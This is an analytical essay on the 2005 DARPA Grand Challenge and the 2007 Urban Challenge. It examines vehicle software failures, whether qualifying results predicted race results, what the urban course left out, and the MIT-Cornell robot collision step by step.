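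H1ghlander officially placed third, although Ackerman puts it second. Popular Science's *Live Reports from the 2005 Darpa Grand Challenge* (2005) recorded that H1ghlander reached the finish before Sandstorm and overshot the line by 20 feet. Sandstorm ranked higher because it had started later and had the shorter time.

Taking 40 minutes off H1ghlander's time would give 6 hours and 34 minutes, about 20 minutes better than Stanley's, but this subtraction is too simple. A healthy H1ghlander would have taken the same gates and bends faster, with more chances to hit something. Stanley also lost time to its laser stalls and to two pauses, totaling 9 minutes and 20 seconds, that officials ordered to keep it clear of H1ghlander. Stanford's team leader, Sebastian Thrun, was generous when he called the victory "a complete act of randomness" and credited it to H1ghlander's engine trouble. H1ghlander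 rolled over in testing and then raced with a bad engine part, which is a reliability problem even if its navigation was excellent.

The fault also makes H1ghlander's third place more impressive than it looks. Its engineers had tuned the software for a vehicle that could reach the speeds the software commanded. Even when the engine couldn't deliver those speeds, the vehicle steered accurately for hours and finished. This is better evidence of robustness than Stanley's victory, although only for one kind of fault.

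### Two programs that ran out of memory

Prospect Eleven, Princeton University's entry, detected obstacles with a pair of cameras. As it moved, its software updated the position of every obstacle it had seen. The team thought the software also discarded obstacles more than about ten feet behind the vehicle, but a bug kept them in memory, as Cattle explains in *If Only We'd Used ANTS Profiler Earlier*. The program was written in C#, which automatically frees an object's memory once nothing else in the program refers to it. The code removed old obstacles from its list, but each one remained registered to receive position updates, and that registration counted as a reference. The computers therefore kept tracking every obstacle the vehicle had passed.

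Before the race, the team had seen the computers slow down and finally stop responding after 40 minutes to an hour of driving, often with the accelerator pressed. The members read through the code but couldn't find the cause, so the night before the race they decided to have the vehicle stop and reboot after 40 minutes. But the failure was triggered by the number of obstacles, not by time, and the roadside had so much more scrub than their test sites that the computers failed after 28 minutes.

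PAVE Princeton's *2005 Grand Challenge* puts the failure at about mile 9.6, the furthest the vehicle had ever driven without a break. (The team's other accounts give 9.3 and 9.8.) A qualifying run took about ten minutes, so repeating the course could not have revealed the bug unless the team had left the software running between runs. Ten short runs are roughly as informative as one long run of the same total length when a fault strikes at random, but they cannot reveal a fault that takes longer than one run to build up.

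The repair changed one line of code in three places. The team then returned to the desert, where the vehicle drove most of the 2005 course and came down Beer Bottle Pass at night without intervention. Cattle, writing in a sponsored review of the tool that found the bug, thought Princeton would most likely have finished the race with the fix. The return trip makes that plausible, but people steered the vehicle around mud and ruts that had not been there on race day, and Atreya, Cattle and colleagues (2006), in *Prospect Eleven*, claim only that it drove "extensive portions" of the course. The vehicle could handle nearly all of the route, but it is less clear whether it could have completed all 132 miles in a single run.

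A different memory error stopped Golem 2, a pickup that the Golem Group had built with the University of California, Los Angeles. Mason, Radford and colleagues (2007) report in *The Golem Group / UCLA Autonomous Ground Vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge* that the pickup covered 22 miles in just under an hour and reached 47 miles per hour. It weaved on a paved bridge because its lasers registered the reflective dots along the centre line as obstacles. Back on dirt, it drove so well that the DARPA observers behind it thought they were following the winner.

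At startup, Golem 2's software reserved more memory than the computer could provide. This did no harm until the record of past sensor readings grew large. The program filed those readings by location, so the record grew only when the truck reached new ground. Golem 2's longest earlier runs had been about ten miles. The team thought that even hours of laps round a track would probably have missed the bug, because each lap would have returned to places already in the record. Even a long test can therefore miss a fault if it repeats the same ground. Stanford's 200-mile run was also on a loop and would have been a poor test for this one.

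The software crash also disabled DARPA's pause function, which needed working software on the truck. The observers could still have disabled the vehicle with a separate button, but they waited in case it recovered. Golem 2 drove through vegetation for more than half a mile until the shaking pulled connectors out of its fuse box and killed the engine. The desert there was empty, so the team lost only the race. Near people, it would be a serious design fault for the pause function to fail together with the driving software, or for the crew to have a reason to delay disabling the vehicle.

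### Did qualifying predict the race?

DARPA told Congress that qualifying and race performance were "highly correlated", and that this confirmed its method of choosing finalists. It gave no correlation coefficient, and its results table lists race distances but not qualifying scores. Other sources contain enough qualifying results for a rough test of this claim.

HeraldNet's *Robot cars ready for desert race* reported that five vehicles completed all four of their qualifying runs. *DARPA Grand Challenge Finalists Announced*, a News-Bot repost on a web forum, named the teams. The table lists them with other teams whose qualifying results are known.

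| Team | Qualifying | Race miles | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (Stanley) | Completed every run | 132 | 1 |
| Red Team (Sandstorm) | Completed every run | 132 | 2 |
| Red Team Too (H1ghlander) | Completed every run | 132 | 3 |
| Gray Team | Did not complete every run | 132 | 4 |
| TerraMax | Completed every run | 132 | 5 |
| Axion Racing | Completed every run | 66 | 7 |
| Golem Group / UCLA | Two crashes, one flawless run | 22 | 14 |
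| IVST | One very fast run past all obstacles | 14 | 18 |
| Princeton | Two poor runs, one fast and flawless | 10 | 19 |
| Cornell | One fast and flawless run | 9 | 20 |

Four of the five consistent vehicles finished the race, compared with one of the other 18. If consistency in qualifying were unrelated to finishing, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3 percent of the time. This is good evidence for DARPA's claim in this form.

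A team's best qualifying run predicted its performance in the desert much less well than its ability to complete four clean runs in a row. Mason and colleagues list the few teams that beat Golem 2's best qualifying times. Apart from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, they were IVST, Princeton and Cornell, and none of those three got past mile 14. Several vehicles could drive the speedway obstacles quickly and cleanly once, but fewer could do it four times in a row.

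The correlation also covers only the vehicles that DARPA let through. The 20 semi-finalists it sent home never drove the course, so nobody knows whether any of them would have finished. Princeton's vehicle almost missed the course too. It hit several trash cans during DARPA's first site visit in May and got into the qualification event only as an alternate, after a second visit in August.

Among the 18 less consistent vehicles, qualifying predicted little that can now be checked. Nine of them had stopped by mile 17.

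### What one run says about the best vehicle

Most of the ranking below fifth place reflects how far each vehicle got before a fault ended its run, and a single such distance is a very noisy measure of reliability. Suppose these faults strike at random, and vehicle A averages 40 miles between them while vehicle B averages 20. A is twice as reliable, but its chance of going further than B in a single race is only 40/(40 + 20), or two in three. In DARPA's table, 17 miles separate ninth place from fourteenth, so the order of those vehicles is weak evidence of which were more reliable.

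The finishers are easier to separate from the rest of the field than from each other. Sixth-placed Team ENSCO stopped at mile 81, 51 miles short of the finish, and the qualifying results also suggest a gap. Stanley, Sandstorm and H1ghlander were probably better desert vehicles than most of the field.

Within that group the order means much less. Stanley beat Sandstorm by 10 minutes and 52 seconds. One filter delayed H1ghlander by almost four times as long, and Stanley's team estimated that its camera saved about 11 minutes. One finish in one attempt is also compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5 to 100 percent. Stanford's 418 clean test miles are much better evidence of reliability than its trophy. Carnegie Mellon's two finishes from two starts are slightly stronger evidence for its method than Stanford's single finish is for Stanley.

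DARPA told Congress that the finishers had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily useful speeds and distances. This was right about capability, since five vehicles had finished and none had the year before. The agency added that building a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments remained a challenge, and that future missions would put unmanned vehicles close to people in places such as cities.

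## 2007: what the Urban Challenge tested and what it left out

DARPA held the Urban Challenge on 3 November 2007 at the former George Air Force Base in Victorville, California, mostly in an abandoned housing area. In 2005, officials had paused one robot whenever another needed to pass it, but now the robots had to share the road with each other and with human drivers. Norman Whitaker, the programme manager, called moving traffic the biggest obstacle yet added to the contest, according to Route Fifty's *Drive time* (2007). The contest's purpose was still military. About half of the American soldiers killed in Iraq by then had died in attacks on vehicles or in vehicle accidents, and FCW's *A race to the technological frontier* (2007) described the robots' tasks as military supply missions.

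### Three missions on a closed base

To finish, a vehicle had to complete three missions totalling about 60 miles within six hours, an average of only ten miles per hour. It had to obey California's traffic rules, and officials gave time penalties for dangerous driving. In *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009) list the skills required at speeds of up to 30 miles per hour: following roads, negotiating intersections, merging, parking and handling abnormal situations without help.

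DARPA gave the vehicles checkpoints to visit and let them choose their own routes, so the distance varied. *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, Oren's eyewitness report, puts the average at 55 miles. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008), the winning team's main paper, gives the length as 85 kilometres, or 53 miles. Between missions each vehicle returned to the start area, where its crew loaded the next set of checkpoints and cleaned its sensors, so no vehicle had to drive the whole distance without that cleaning.

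The sources disagree about how much traffic there was. Urmson and colleagues, from the winning team, count about 50 human-driven cars besides the 11 robots, while DARPA lists 30 Ford Tauruses and more than 50 vehicles in total. Thirty Tauruses, 11 robots and 11 chase vehicles make 52, so the winning team's figure probably includes nearly every vehicle on the course. Professional drivers, not typical motorists, drove the Tauruses, which DARPA had fitted with safety cages, race seats and fire systems.

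### The map and the checkpoints

In *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*, Leonard, How and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team compare the route file to the street map in a car's satellite navigator. The file gave the positions of roads, intersections and parking spaces, and the number of lanes. It also marked the stop lines, so a vehicle could stop in the right place without recognising a stop sign. Leonard and colleagues recall receiving the file 24 hours before the race, but DARPA dates this to 1 November, two days before. The list of checkpoints came separately, five minutes before each vehicle's launch.

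DARPA argued that the event was "a truly autonomous driving test" because no team knew its missions in advance. That is fair for route choice, but choosing a route through a known street network is one of the easier parts of driving. Boss, Carnegie Mellon's Chevrolet Tahoe, treated each waypoint as a node in a graph and each legal connection between waypoints as an edge, weighted mainly by travel time. Its software calculated the path with the lowest total weight from every node to the next checkpoint. When Boss found a road blocked, the software added a large penalty to that edge's weight and recalculated. The penalty then halved at regular intervals, so that Boss would eventually go back to check whether the road had cleared.

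Perceiving the road is harder, and the file helped a great deal with this. Boss's team traced the shapes of the roads by hand from aerial images. They had also written software to work out the shape of an unfamiliar road from kerbs and obstacles, but left it off in the final because the waypoints and images were detailed enough.

MIT had prepared for a harder test, building Talos, a Land Rover, to find lanes mainly with its own sensors because satellite positioning is unreliable among tall buildings and an enemy can jam it. Talos completed the navigation qualifying course without any additions to the route file. When it became clear that the final would not test lane-finding, the team added about 100 waypoints to improve its chances. According to MIT Technology Review's *MIT Comes in Fourth at Urban Challenge, Plays by Different Rules* (2007), the leaders of the winning teams said they had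 programmed in satellite coordinates along the course. MIT's leader, John Leonard, had not realised that DARPA would let teams look over the course beforehand.

The final therefore favoured vehicles that made good use of an accurate map. It provided little evidence about how they would drive with an outdated one, and Talos's fourth place does not show that MIT's approach would have been worse with such a map.

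Even with an accurate map, a vehicle had to determine its position on that map. Boss used lasers pointed at the road to detect painted lane markings, which are usually brighter than the surface around them. Its software compared each marking's measured position with its position on the map and added a fraction of the difference to a running correction. During the final, the estimated position error exceeded half a metre for more than 16 minutes and peaked at 2.5 metres. Without the correction, Boss would probably have spent significant time off the road or in the wrong lane.

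The team had also tested this method by putting aluminium caps over the satellite antennas, and Boss stayed in its lane for more than 5.7 kilometres without a signal. This is better evidence of robustness to lost satellite positioning than the race provided. DARPA's evaluation criteria, as listed on the blog Nuit Blanche (2007), did include a GPS outage, but a street of old houses blocks much less of the sky than a street of office towers.

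### Three qualifying courses

DARPA visited 53 of the 89 registered teams, whose vehicles had to pass stopped cars and handle simple intersections during the visit. It then invited 35 teams (36 according to Urmson and colleagues) to an eight-day qualification event at the same base, with three courses that each focused on different skills.

Area A tested merging. Vehicles had to circulate on a tight course, joining and turning across two-way traffic, and many found this the hardest of the three. Boss's software calculated the gap it needed as

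T_required = T_action + T_delay + T_spacing

where T_action is the time needed to cross the intersection from a standstill, T_delay is the longest delay in the system's response, and T_spacing is a margin between vehicles. For each approaching car, the software divided the distance to the point of conflict by the car's speed, using a deliberately high estimate of the speed. Boss moved off only if every car's arrival time had stayed above T_required for a full second. When joining a lane, it also allowed for the time needed to get up to speed.

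Suppose the three terms add up to seven seconds. A car approaching at 30 miles per hour must then be at least 94 metres away. At 65 miles per hour it must be 203 metres away, just beyond the 200-metre maximum range of the radars that Boss could point down side roads. The method was sound, but the low speed limits made it much easier for the sensors to detect cars far enough away.

MIT's results depended heavily on one setting, the required gap. Before Talos's first run in Area A, it rose from 8 to 13 seconds, partly because the team was being cautious and partly because a bug fix had an unexpected effect. Gaps that long were rare, and Talos completed 7 laps in 24 minutes. For the second run, the team reduced the gap to 9 seconds and let the software plan its path while Talos waited. Talos then completed 10 laps in 12 minutes. Both runs were safe, but the long waits in the first would have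 angered drivers behind Talos.

Area B tested navigation over 2.8 miles with no moving traffic. Vehicles had to stay in their lane, steer past parked cars and other obstacles, and pull into and back out of a parking space between two cars.

Area C tested how vehicles handled four-way intersections and blocked roads. At a four-way stop, the first vehicle to arrive goes first. Boss's software drew a zone reaching three metres back from each stop line and recorded when a vehicle's front bumper entered it. To settle near ties, it adjusted the times by about half a second in favour of vehicles on the right. In the second half of the course, vehicles met a roadblock and had to turn round and find another route.

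The desert races had been poor at showing which skill a vehicle lacked, and separate courses made this easier to see. But a vehicle could evidently qualify without mastering every skill. MIT's vehicle, Talos, reached the final despite problems in all three of its attempts at Area C. It drove around the roadblock instead of turning back in the first, left the road until officials intervened in the second, and finished the third only after its crew repositioned it. The courses also did not test how robots would react to one another, and in the final Talos collided with other slow-moving robots.

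### Eleven starters and six finishers

DARPA chose 11 finalists. Officials removed five during the first mission, two for driving so slowly that they held up the others. The remaining six finished, four within the six-hour limit. Urmson and colleagues report that three completed the course without human intervention and the other three needed minor help.

Boss won in 4 hours, 10 minutes and 20 seconds, about 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's Junior and 26 minutes ahead of Virginia Tech's Odin. MIT came fourth, and Cornell and the University of Pennsylvania also finished. DARPA has published conflicting accounts of who crossed the line first. In its original account, Junior finished at 1:43 p.m. and Boss a minute later, but its later timeline has Boss finishing at 1:43 and Junior 19 minutes later. Oren, who was there, also saw Junior finish first. In the later timeline, DARPA seems to have confused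 the order at the line with the official times, which allowed for staggered starts and pauses.

As in 2005, speed limits kept the leaders close together. Boss averaged 24.5 kilometres per hour while moving, and its team calculated that even a perfect run would have averaged 26.2. The team also estimated that a person could have saved Boss about 15 minutes by helping it three times. Given such delays, a 19-minute lead is fairly weak evidence that Boss was the better driver, though finishing without intervention was a considerable achievement for any of the three.

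### How Boss recognised a vehicle

Boss carried 17 sensors, including radars, several types of lidar and satellite positioning. The main one was a spinning Velodyne lidar with 64 lasers. Boss used these sensors to measure where objects were and how fast they moved, but its software made little attempt to identify what the objects were.

The software classified an object as a vehicle only if it had recently moved and was in a lane or a parking lot. It marked an object as having moved after about 0.4 seconds of motion, and kept the mark until the object had been still for about ten seconds. The ten-second delay kept the software from reclassifying a car as an obstacle each time the car paused at a stop sign.

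The rule worked in Victorville because nearly everything that moved on the course was a car or truck. Parked cars could safely count as fixed obstacles while they stayed parked. However, Boss would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car while it tried to tell them apart, which wasted time but didn't risk a collision with the barrel.

On an ordinary street, the same rule could be dangerous. Boss's software predicted that moving objects on a road would follow the lanes. Someone walking across the street would count as a vehicle after 0.4 seconds, and the software would probably predict that they were about to turn and drive along the lane. Boss could then brake for the wrong place. A person standing still at the kerb would not count as a road user, even if any human driver could see that they were about to cross.

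Traffic lights would cause a different problem. A queue at a red light can stand still for a minute, but the marks on its cars would expire after about ten seconds. As Urmson and colleagues explain in their 2009 article, the software added objects to its map of fixed obstacles once their marks had expired, so Boss might have tried to drive around the queue.

A simple rule has fewer ways to go wrong, and this one suited the operating domain that DARPA had set, so neither problem means that the engineers did poor work. The team wrote that human-level urban driving would need a richer representation of the surroundings, but the race could not show how much Boss needed one.

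### What was missing from the streets

Urmson and colleagues wrote that pedestrians, traffic lights, varied weather and dense traffic make real cities considerably more complicated than the course. Descriptions of the event show other omissions. Writing in Communications of the ACM before the race, Sebastian Thrun of Stanford listed the skills it required, all of which concerned roads and other vehicles. He also looked forward to cars that could drive "us (not just themselves)".

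| Condition | In the 2007 final | What its absence spared the teams | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | Absent | Recognising people and predicting movement across lanes | Urmson and colleagues |
| Cyclists | Not part of the traffic described | Tracking small, slow road users and leaving room to pass them | Inferred from DARPA and Communications of the ACM |
| Traffic lights | Absent | Finding the right signal, reading its colour and waiting in long queues | Urmson and colleagues |
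| Bad weather | No varied weather | Sensing through rain, fog or snow, and braking on slippery roads | Urmson and colleagues |
| Night | Start at sunrise, first finishers by early afternoon | Finding lanes with cameras in the dark and coping with headlight glare | DARPA |
| Dense traffic | Rare, though Area A had tested it in qualifying | Merging when nobody leaves a comfortable gap | Urmson and colleagues |
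| Passengers | None | Smooth braking, and stopping where people can get in and out | Communications of the ACM |
| High speeds | Posted limit of 25 miles per hour | Seeing and stopping over motorway distances | Oren |

Some of these omissions mattered more than others. Darkness might not have affected Boss much, since lidar and radar emit their own signals, but it could have been harder on Talos, which used cameras to find lane markings. Pedestrians would have challenged basic assumptions in the design of both vehicles. MIT had avoided identifying vehicles explicitly, and its software treated anything slow as a fixed obstacle.

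DARPA did not explain in its account of the event why it left these conditions out, but safety is an obvious reason for excluding pedestrians. The agency laid more than four miles of concrete barriers, sent a chase vehicle after every robot and could stop all the robots at once. Even so, a robot hit one of the traffic cars during qualifying, whose driver was protected by a safety cage. In the final, officials stopped TerraMax, the 12-ton truck, just before it would have hit a building.

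DARPA more likely left out traffic lights and pedestrians for feasibility than for safety. Traffic lights endanger nobody, and DARPA could have used dummies to test braking for pedestrians. Whitaker described each challenge as a step up from the last, and adding moving traffic was already a large step. Five of the 11 finalists failed even without pedestrians or traffic lights. Adding both might have produced another race with no finishers, as in 2004, and revealed less about merging and intersections.

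The omissions were serious for DARPA's military purpose, though. A supply convoy in an Iraqi city would have had to drive among pedestrians, possibly with its satellite signals jammed. Whitaker expected an intermediate phase between the competition and any military purchase of such vehicles, and thought more commercial development might be necessary first.

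## 2007: the collisions and stalls, step by step

About four and a half hours into the final, two of the six vehicles that would finish it collided at walking pace. Skynet, Cornell's Chevrolet Tahoe, had been stopping and starting at the entrance to a traffic circle, and Talos, MIT's Land Rover, pulled out to pass it. Both vehicles came away with scrapes. The two teams then combined their logs, and *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller et al., 2008) traces what each vehicle's software had been doing. The weather was fine, and both vehicles had already handled many similar situations that day.

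### Skynet stops in a clear junction

Cornell's software built each lane by joining DARPA's waypoints with straight lines and growing a polygon around them. This works well on a straight road, but on a sharp bend the polygon can leave out much of the real lane. At the entrance to the circle, concrete barriers on the right took up much of the polygon. The planner searched for paths only inside the polygon, so a small error in the measured position of a barrier could leave it with no path, and Skynet would brake. The polygon also forced Skynet to drive close to the barriers, and its lasers and radars gave more false readings within 1.5 metres of an object.

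Most of these stops cleared within one or two planning cycles, at ten cycles a second. The stop that led to the collision went differently:

1. The software assigned some sensor readings to the wrong object, which created a phantom obstacle partway into the lane. Skynet braked hard.
2. The phantom disappeared after about two seconds, but by then the planner had declared the lane blocked and entered a recovery mode. Skynet reversed towards the stop line. (Fletcher and colleagues give the distance as one car length in one passage and about three in another.)
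3. Skynet tried the turn again, still in recovery mode and now disregarding small obstacles. Errors in the laser readings again left it without a path, so the software moved to its highest recovery level and dropped the lane boundaries.
4. The barriers still seemed to block the way. The team had ruled out a second reverse at this level, to prevent an endless loop, so the software started a timer and waited.
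5. A slight change in the readings opened a path, and Skynet moved off just as Talos was passing on its left.

Skynet's traffic-monitoring software ignored Talos because Talos was outside the lane polygon. Moments earlier, the planner had stopped using the lane boundaries to limit Skynet's own path, but the software evidently still used them to determine which other cars were relevant. The path planner also ignored Talos, because Talos was not yet in front. Skynet's side lasers scanned vertically, so they gave only a rough position and no speed. The software began to track Talos as a moving object one second before impact, when the front lasers detected it.

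Fletcher and colleagues call the collision inevitable by that point, since Skynet had barriers on one side and Talos on the other. But it may still have been avoidable. Skynet was moving at about 1.5 metres a second, and moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared would have stopped it in half a second and less than 40 centimetres. Its speed and heading did not change before the impact.

Oren, who watched the race, reported a different cause for the stall. A Cornell team member told him that a throttle controller had a bug. Skynet may have had that bug too, but the logs are better evidence of what caused this stall.

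### Talos pulls out to pass

Talos should have been waiting behind Skynet's chase vehicle. Two lanes had merged into one shortly before the junction, and a bug in MIT's map software made the remaining lane three metres too wide on the left, so Talos drove past the chase vehicle as it would a car parked at the roadside. Talos stopped when Skynet reversed onto the spot Talos was heading for, then pulled up to the stop line once Skynet had moved forward again.

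MIT's software reported an object as moving only if its measured speed was above 3.0 metres per second, or about 6.7 miles per hour. Skynet was moving at half that speed, so the software treated it as a cluster of static objects. If Skynet had been moving faster than the threshold, the software would have marked the ground ahead of Skynet as off limits, and Talos would have given way. The software also normally kept Talos a few car lengths behind a vehicle that blocked its lane. The team had switched this off inside junctions because it assumed that stationary objects there would be signposts, traffic islands or trees.

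Talos planned a path that ran between Skynet and the left-hand lane boundary, then turned right into the circle. The pass would have worked if Skynet had stayed still.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 second before contact | Skynet's software begins to track Talos as a moving object |
| 550 milliseconds before | Talos's planner finds that its path is no longer safe and has no replacement |
| About 500 milliseconds before | Talos is too close for Skynet's sensors, and Skynet's software assumes that it will keep its speed and heading |
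| 400 milliseconds before | Talos is coasting when the officials' pause command takes effect |
| Contact | Talos is moving at 1.5 metres a second |
| 750 milliseconds after | Talos comes to rest |

Talos slowed from about 2 to 1.5 metres a second in the last 550 milliseconds, so it travelled about a metre after its plan failed. The officials' command came 150 milliseconds after that failure. People usually take longer than that to notice something and press a button, so the official had almost certainly seen the danger before Talos's software detected it.

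When the planner had no safe path left, it made the car brake as hard as possible while still steering along the last workable path. Here that path curved right, towards Skynet. Fletcher and colleagues concluded that the planner should have been allowed to cross a lane boundary to avoid a collision.

### A habit from Area A

Both teams had tuned their vehicles to get inside the lane quickly. This was right for Area A, the qualifying course for merging, where a slow entry would have left a vehicle facing heavy oncoming traffic beside concrete walls. Drifting wide for a few metres would have been much less risky on the circle, where traffic ran one way. The software did not distinguish between the two settings, so both vehicles headed for the best angle of entry into the same lane. Fletcher and colleagues describe this as a funnelling effect.

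It is hard to judge how much this contributed, because several other things also had to go wrong. But it clearly shows how preparing for a test can reduce robustness. The tuning helped in Area A but stayed in place on a road where the reason for it no longer applied.

### Phantom obstacles and missed vehicles

Before software can measure an object's speed, it has to decide which sensor readings belong to that object. Cornell treated this as a problem of probability:

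p(N, X | Z) = p(N | Z) × p(X | N, Z)

Z stands for all the sensor readings so far, N for the assignment of those readings to obstacles, and X for the obstacles' positions and speeds. The first factor covers which readings belong together, and the second covers where the obstacles are if that grouping is right. The software sampled possible groupings at random and tracked the obstacles implied by each. This let it follow slow objects, but a wrong grouping could produce a false obstacle that remained until enough evidence accumulated against it.

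MIT found the grouping too noisy to use for static objects. It passed their raw outlines to the planner and tracked only groups of readings that were clearly moving. The high speed threshold was there because still objects can appear to move. Suppose Talos drives past a narrow gap at distance a, through which its lidar can see a patch of wall at distance b. As Talos moves forward at speed v, the visible patch slides backwards along the wall at

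v × (b − a) / a

If the wall is twice as far away as the gap, the patch moves at Talos's speed in the opposite direction, like an oncoming car. A threshold of 3.0 metres a second removes this phantom only while Talos is driving more slowly than that. If Talos were driving at its top speed of 25 miles per hour, the phantom would appear to approach at the same speed.

With a threshold of one metre a second, Talos would have classed Skynet as moving, but it would also have mistaken more walls for moving cars and had to brake or wait for them. Cornell had accepted some phantom obstacles and MIT some missed vehicles, and both errors occurred together at the circle. People walk at about 1.4 metres a second, so MIT's setting would also have classed most pedestrians as static.

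Until June 2007, MIT's software had tried to identify vehicles by their size and their position in a lane. On one mission, sensor noise made the software briefly lose track of a waiting car. When the car reappeared under a new identity number, the software treated it as a later arrival, and Talos went out of turn. After this failure, the team stopped labelling vehicles altogether.

Better recognition would not have been an easy fix either. After the race, MIT ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded camera images. It found Skynet and the chase vehicle in only a fraction of the frames, and it falsely detected vehicles among the trees. Boss, the winner, continued to treat an object as a vehicle for about ten seconds after it stopped. A similar rule would probably have helped Talos with Skynet, but not with a car that Talos had never observed moving. Even a perfect detector cannot determine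 when a stopped car will start moving, and Skynet looked much like the parked cars that Talos had passed in qualifying.

### Six other encounters

Fletcher and colleagues list seven collisions and close calls between robots. The other robots involved were Ben (University of Pennsylvania), Knight Rider (University of Central Florida), Caroline (Team CarOLO), Odin (Virginia Tech) and XAV-250, a Ford pickup entered by a team called Intelligent Vehicle Systems.

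| Time into race | Vehicles | What happened | Whom officials paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet overtook a queue behind the stalled Knight Rider and met two oncoming robots in turn | Skynet and XAV-250, then Skynet again |
| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben changed lanes towards the stationary Knight Rider | Knight Rider, then Ben |
| 2 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path | Both |
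| 3 h | Caroline, Talos | They collided in an open area without lanes | Both, after contact |
| 4 h | Odin, Talos | Both entered a junction, and Talos braked and turned hard left | Neither |
| 4 h 30 min | Skynet, Talos | They collided at the traffic circle | Talos, 400 milliseconds before contact |
| 5 h 20 min | Ben, Talos | Talos turned across Ben's path, and Ben stopped | No pause reported |

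The list contains two contacts. Urmson and colleagues, from the Boss team, reported only one vehicle-to-vehicle collision, and Oren called the later contact the first of the event. Two is the better count, because Leonard and colleagues also describe both contacts in their account of Talos, with details from its logs. In the earlier one, Talos was driving between a fence and Caroline, which its software treated as a static obstacle. Caroline had been stationary but then crept forward. Talos kept replanning its path round Caroline and braked too late.

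Encounters with Odin and Ben exposed a related weakness in Talos. Talos correctly gave way to each of them at first, but each then stopped at the junction. Talos's software calculated a car's arrival time by dividing its distance by its speed, which gave an infinite time for a stopped car. The software treated this as a clear road, so Talos set off, and in both cases the other robot did too.

Talos therefore misjudged a stopped or creeping robot in four of the seven incidents. Its share of the list may be inflated because MIT had access to its own logs, while the other sources were race-day video and the logs and comments of a few other teams. Still, Talos made four similar errors involving four different robots in less than two and a half hours, which suggests a lasting weakness rather than bad luck at one junction.

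### Outcomes that the pauses hid

In four of the seven incidents, officials paused at least one vehicle before the outcome was clear. When Caroline turned across Talos's path, Talos began an emergency stop just before the pause command arrived, so it would probably have stopped on its own. Whether Caroline would have avoided Talos is unknown.

In the first encounter, the XAV-250 truck met Skynet in its lane. The truck's team reports in *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* (McBride, Ivan and colleagues, 2008) that the truck slowed down and took evasive action. It may have begun to do so, but officials paused both vehicles and then let the truck drive past, so the encounter is weak evidence that the truck could have resolved the situation alone.

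Ben arrived next. According to Fletcher and colleagues, it stopped because Skynet blocked its way, and got through after the driver of Skynet's chase vehicle made room. Ben's own chase driver mounted the kerb rather than pass in front of Skynet, although Ben had just shown there was enough space on the road. Oren, apparently watching the same traffic jam, described Ben threading "perfectly" between the stopped vehicles while the spectators cheered.

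Half an hour later, officials paused Knight Rider in the right-hand lane because it had become separated from its chase vehicle, which was stuck behind Ben. They expected Ben to continue in the left-hand lane and the chase vehicle to catch up. But the pause created a danger of collision, because Ben had already checked the right-hand lane and started to move into it. Officials then had to pause Ben as well, so nobody learned whether Ben would have noticed in time that Knight Rider had stopped.

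### Boss's faults

Boss is not on the list of encounters, but it had several faults of its own. During qualifying it put two wheels on a kerb while making a U-turn, and raised a cloud of dust as it backed off. Its software marked the dust as an obstacle, and an overhanging branch made it seem there was no room to reverse. The software would normally have cleared the mark once the dust settled, but this dust had risen at the edge of the sensors' blind spot, where obstacles were never cleared. Boss turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute before it had moved enough to detect that the space was empty. The team later removed the special treatment of the blind spot.

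Just before the final, Boss lost its satellite signal. The team concluded that the most likely cause was interference from a Jumbotron, a giant television screen, newly placed near the start. Officials switched the screen off, and Boss restarted its receivers and set out normally. XAV-250's team had similar interference in testing, when the vehicle's own spinning lidar jammed its satellite receiver. On a public road, nobody would have turned off the screen, and the race did not show how Boss would have coped with starting without a signal.

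In the first mission, Boss queued properly behind a vehicle at a stop line but did not move when that vehicle drove off. Before searching for a path, the planner quickly checked whether its goal was free. A bug kept it from updating the list of moving vehicles before this check, so it kept rejecting a goal that was now free. Eventually the recovery software triggered a U-turn. The detour added 2.7 kilometres, or about seven minutes at Boss's average speed, over a third of its winning margin.

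Pauses also changed what Boss's software did next, once for the better and once for the worse. The helpful pause came in qualifying, after a bug had placed a recovery goal about 30 metres behind Boss. Officials paused Boss while it was reversing towards that goal, and the pause erased the recovery history. When Boss again reached the parked cars it had met earlier, the software set a correct goal ahead of them, and Boss got past. Without the pause, it might have reversed the whole 30 metres.

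In the final, Boss, the eventual winner, misjudged the angle of an oncoming robot and swerved close to a concrete wall. Officials then paused the whole course because of trouble elsewhere, which stopped Boss mid-manoeuvre. After the restart, its software calculated that it was too near the wall to move safely. Boss turned its wheels for about a minute until its estimated position drifted by about two centimetres, and this small error was just enough for the planner to find a path. The team wrote that Boss had almost become stuck for good.

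### When a stuck vehicle relaxes its rules

All three of these vehicles had recovery modes, partly because officials removed vehicles that held up traffic. When Boss got stuck in a lane, its software tried goals 20, 30 and 40 metres ahead, then one 10 metres behind to get a different view of the obstruction. If a second round failed, it ordered a U-turn or, on a one-way road, dropped the requirement to stay near the lane. As a last resort, if Boss had not moved a metre in five minutes, the software picked a random goal nearby. Urmson and colleagues considered this recovery system a key reason for their victory.

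Talos had a timer that ran while the car made no progress. After 10 seconds behind a stationary vehicle, Talos could try to pass. As the delay grew, the software reduced the 30-centimetre safety margin around obstacles to zero, and after 30 seconds it allowed Talos to drive over kerbs. After 80 seconds it relaxed the lane boundaries and other limits. The timer froze when officials paused the car, whereas a pause erased Boss's recovery history.

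In these modes, the software treats a lack of progress as a sign that the vehicle's perception is wrong, which is often true. On a steep gravel road in the final, MIT's software mistook the curved surface for kerbs. Talos stopped there repeatedly and continued each time after a timer had lifted the rule about kerbs. Without the timer, it might never have finished. In qualifying, though, the same logic had let Talos drive round a real roadblock, because the timer measured only the length of the delay, not whether the obstacle was real.

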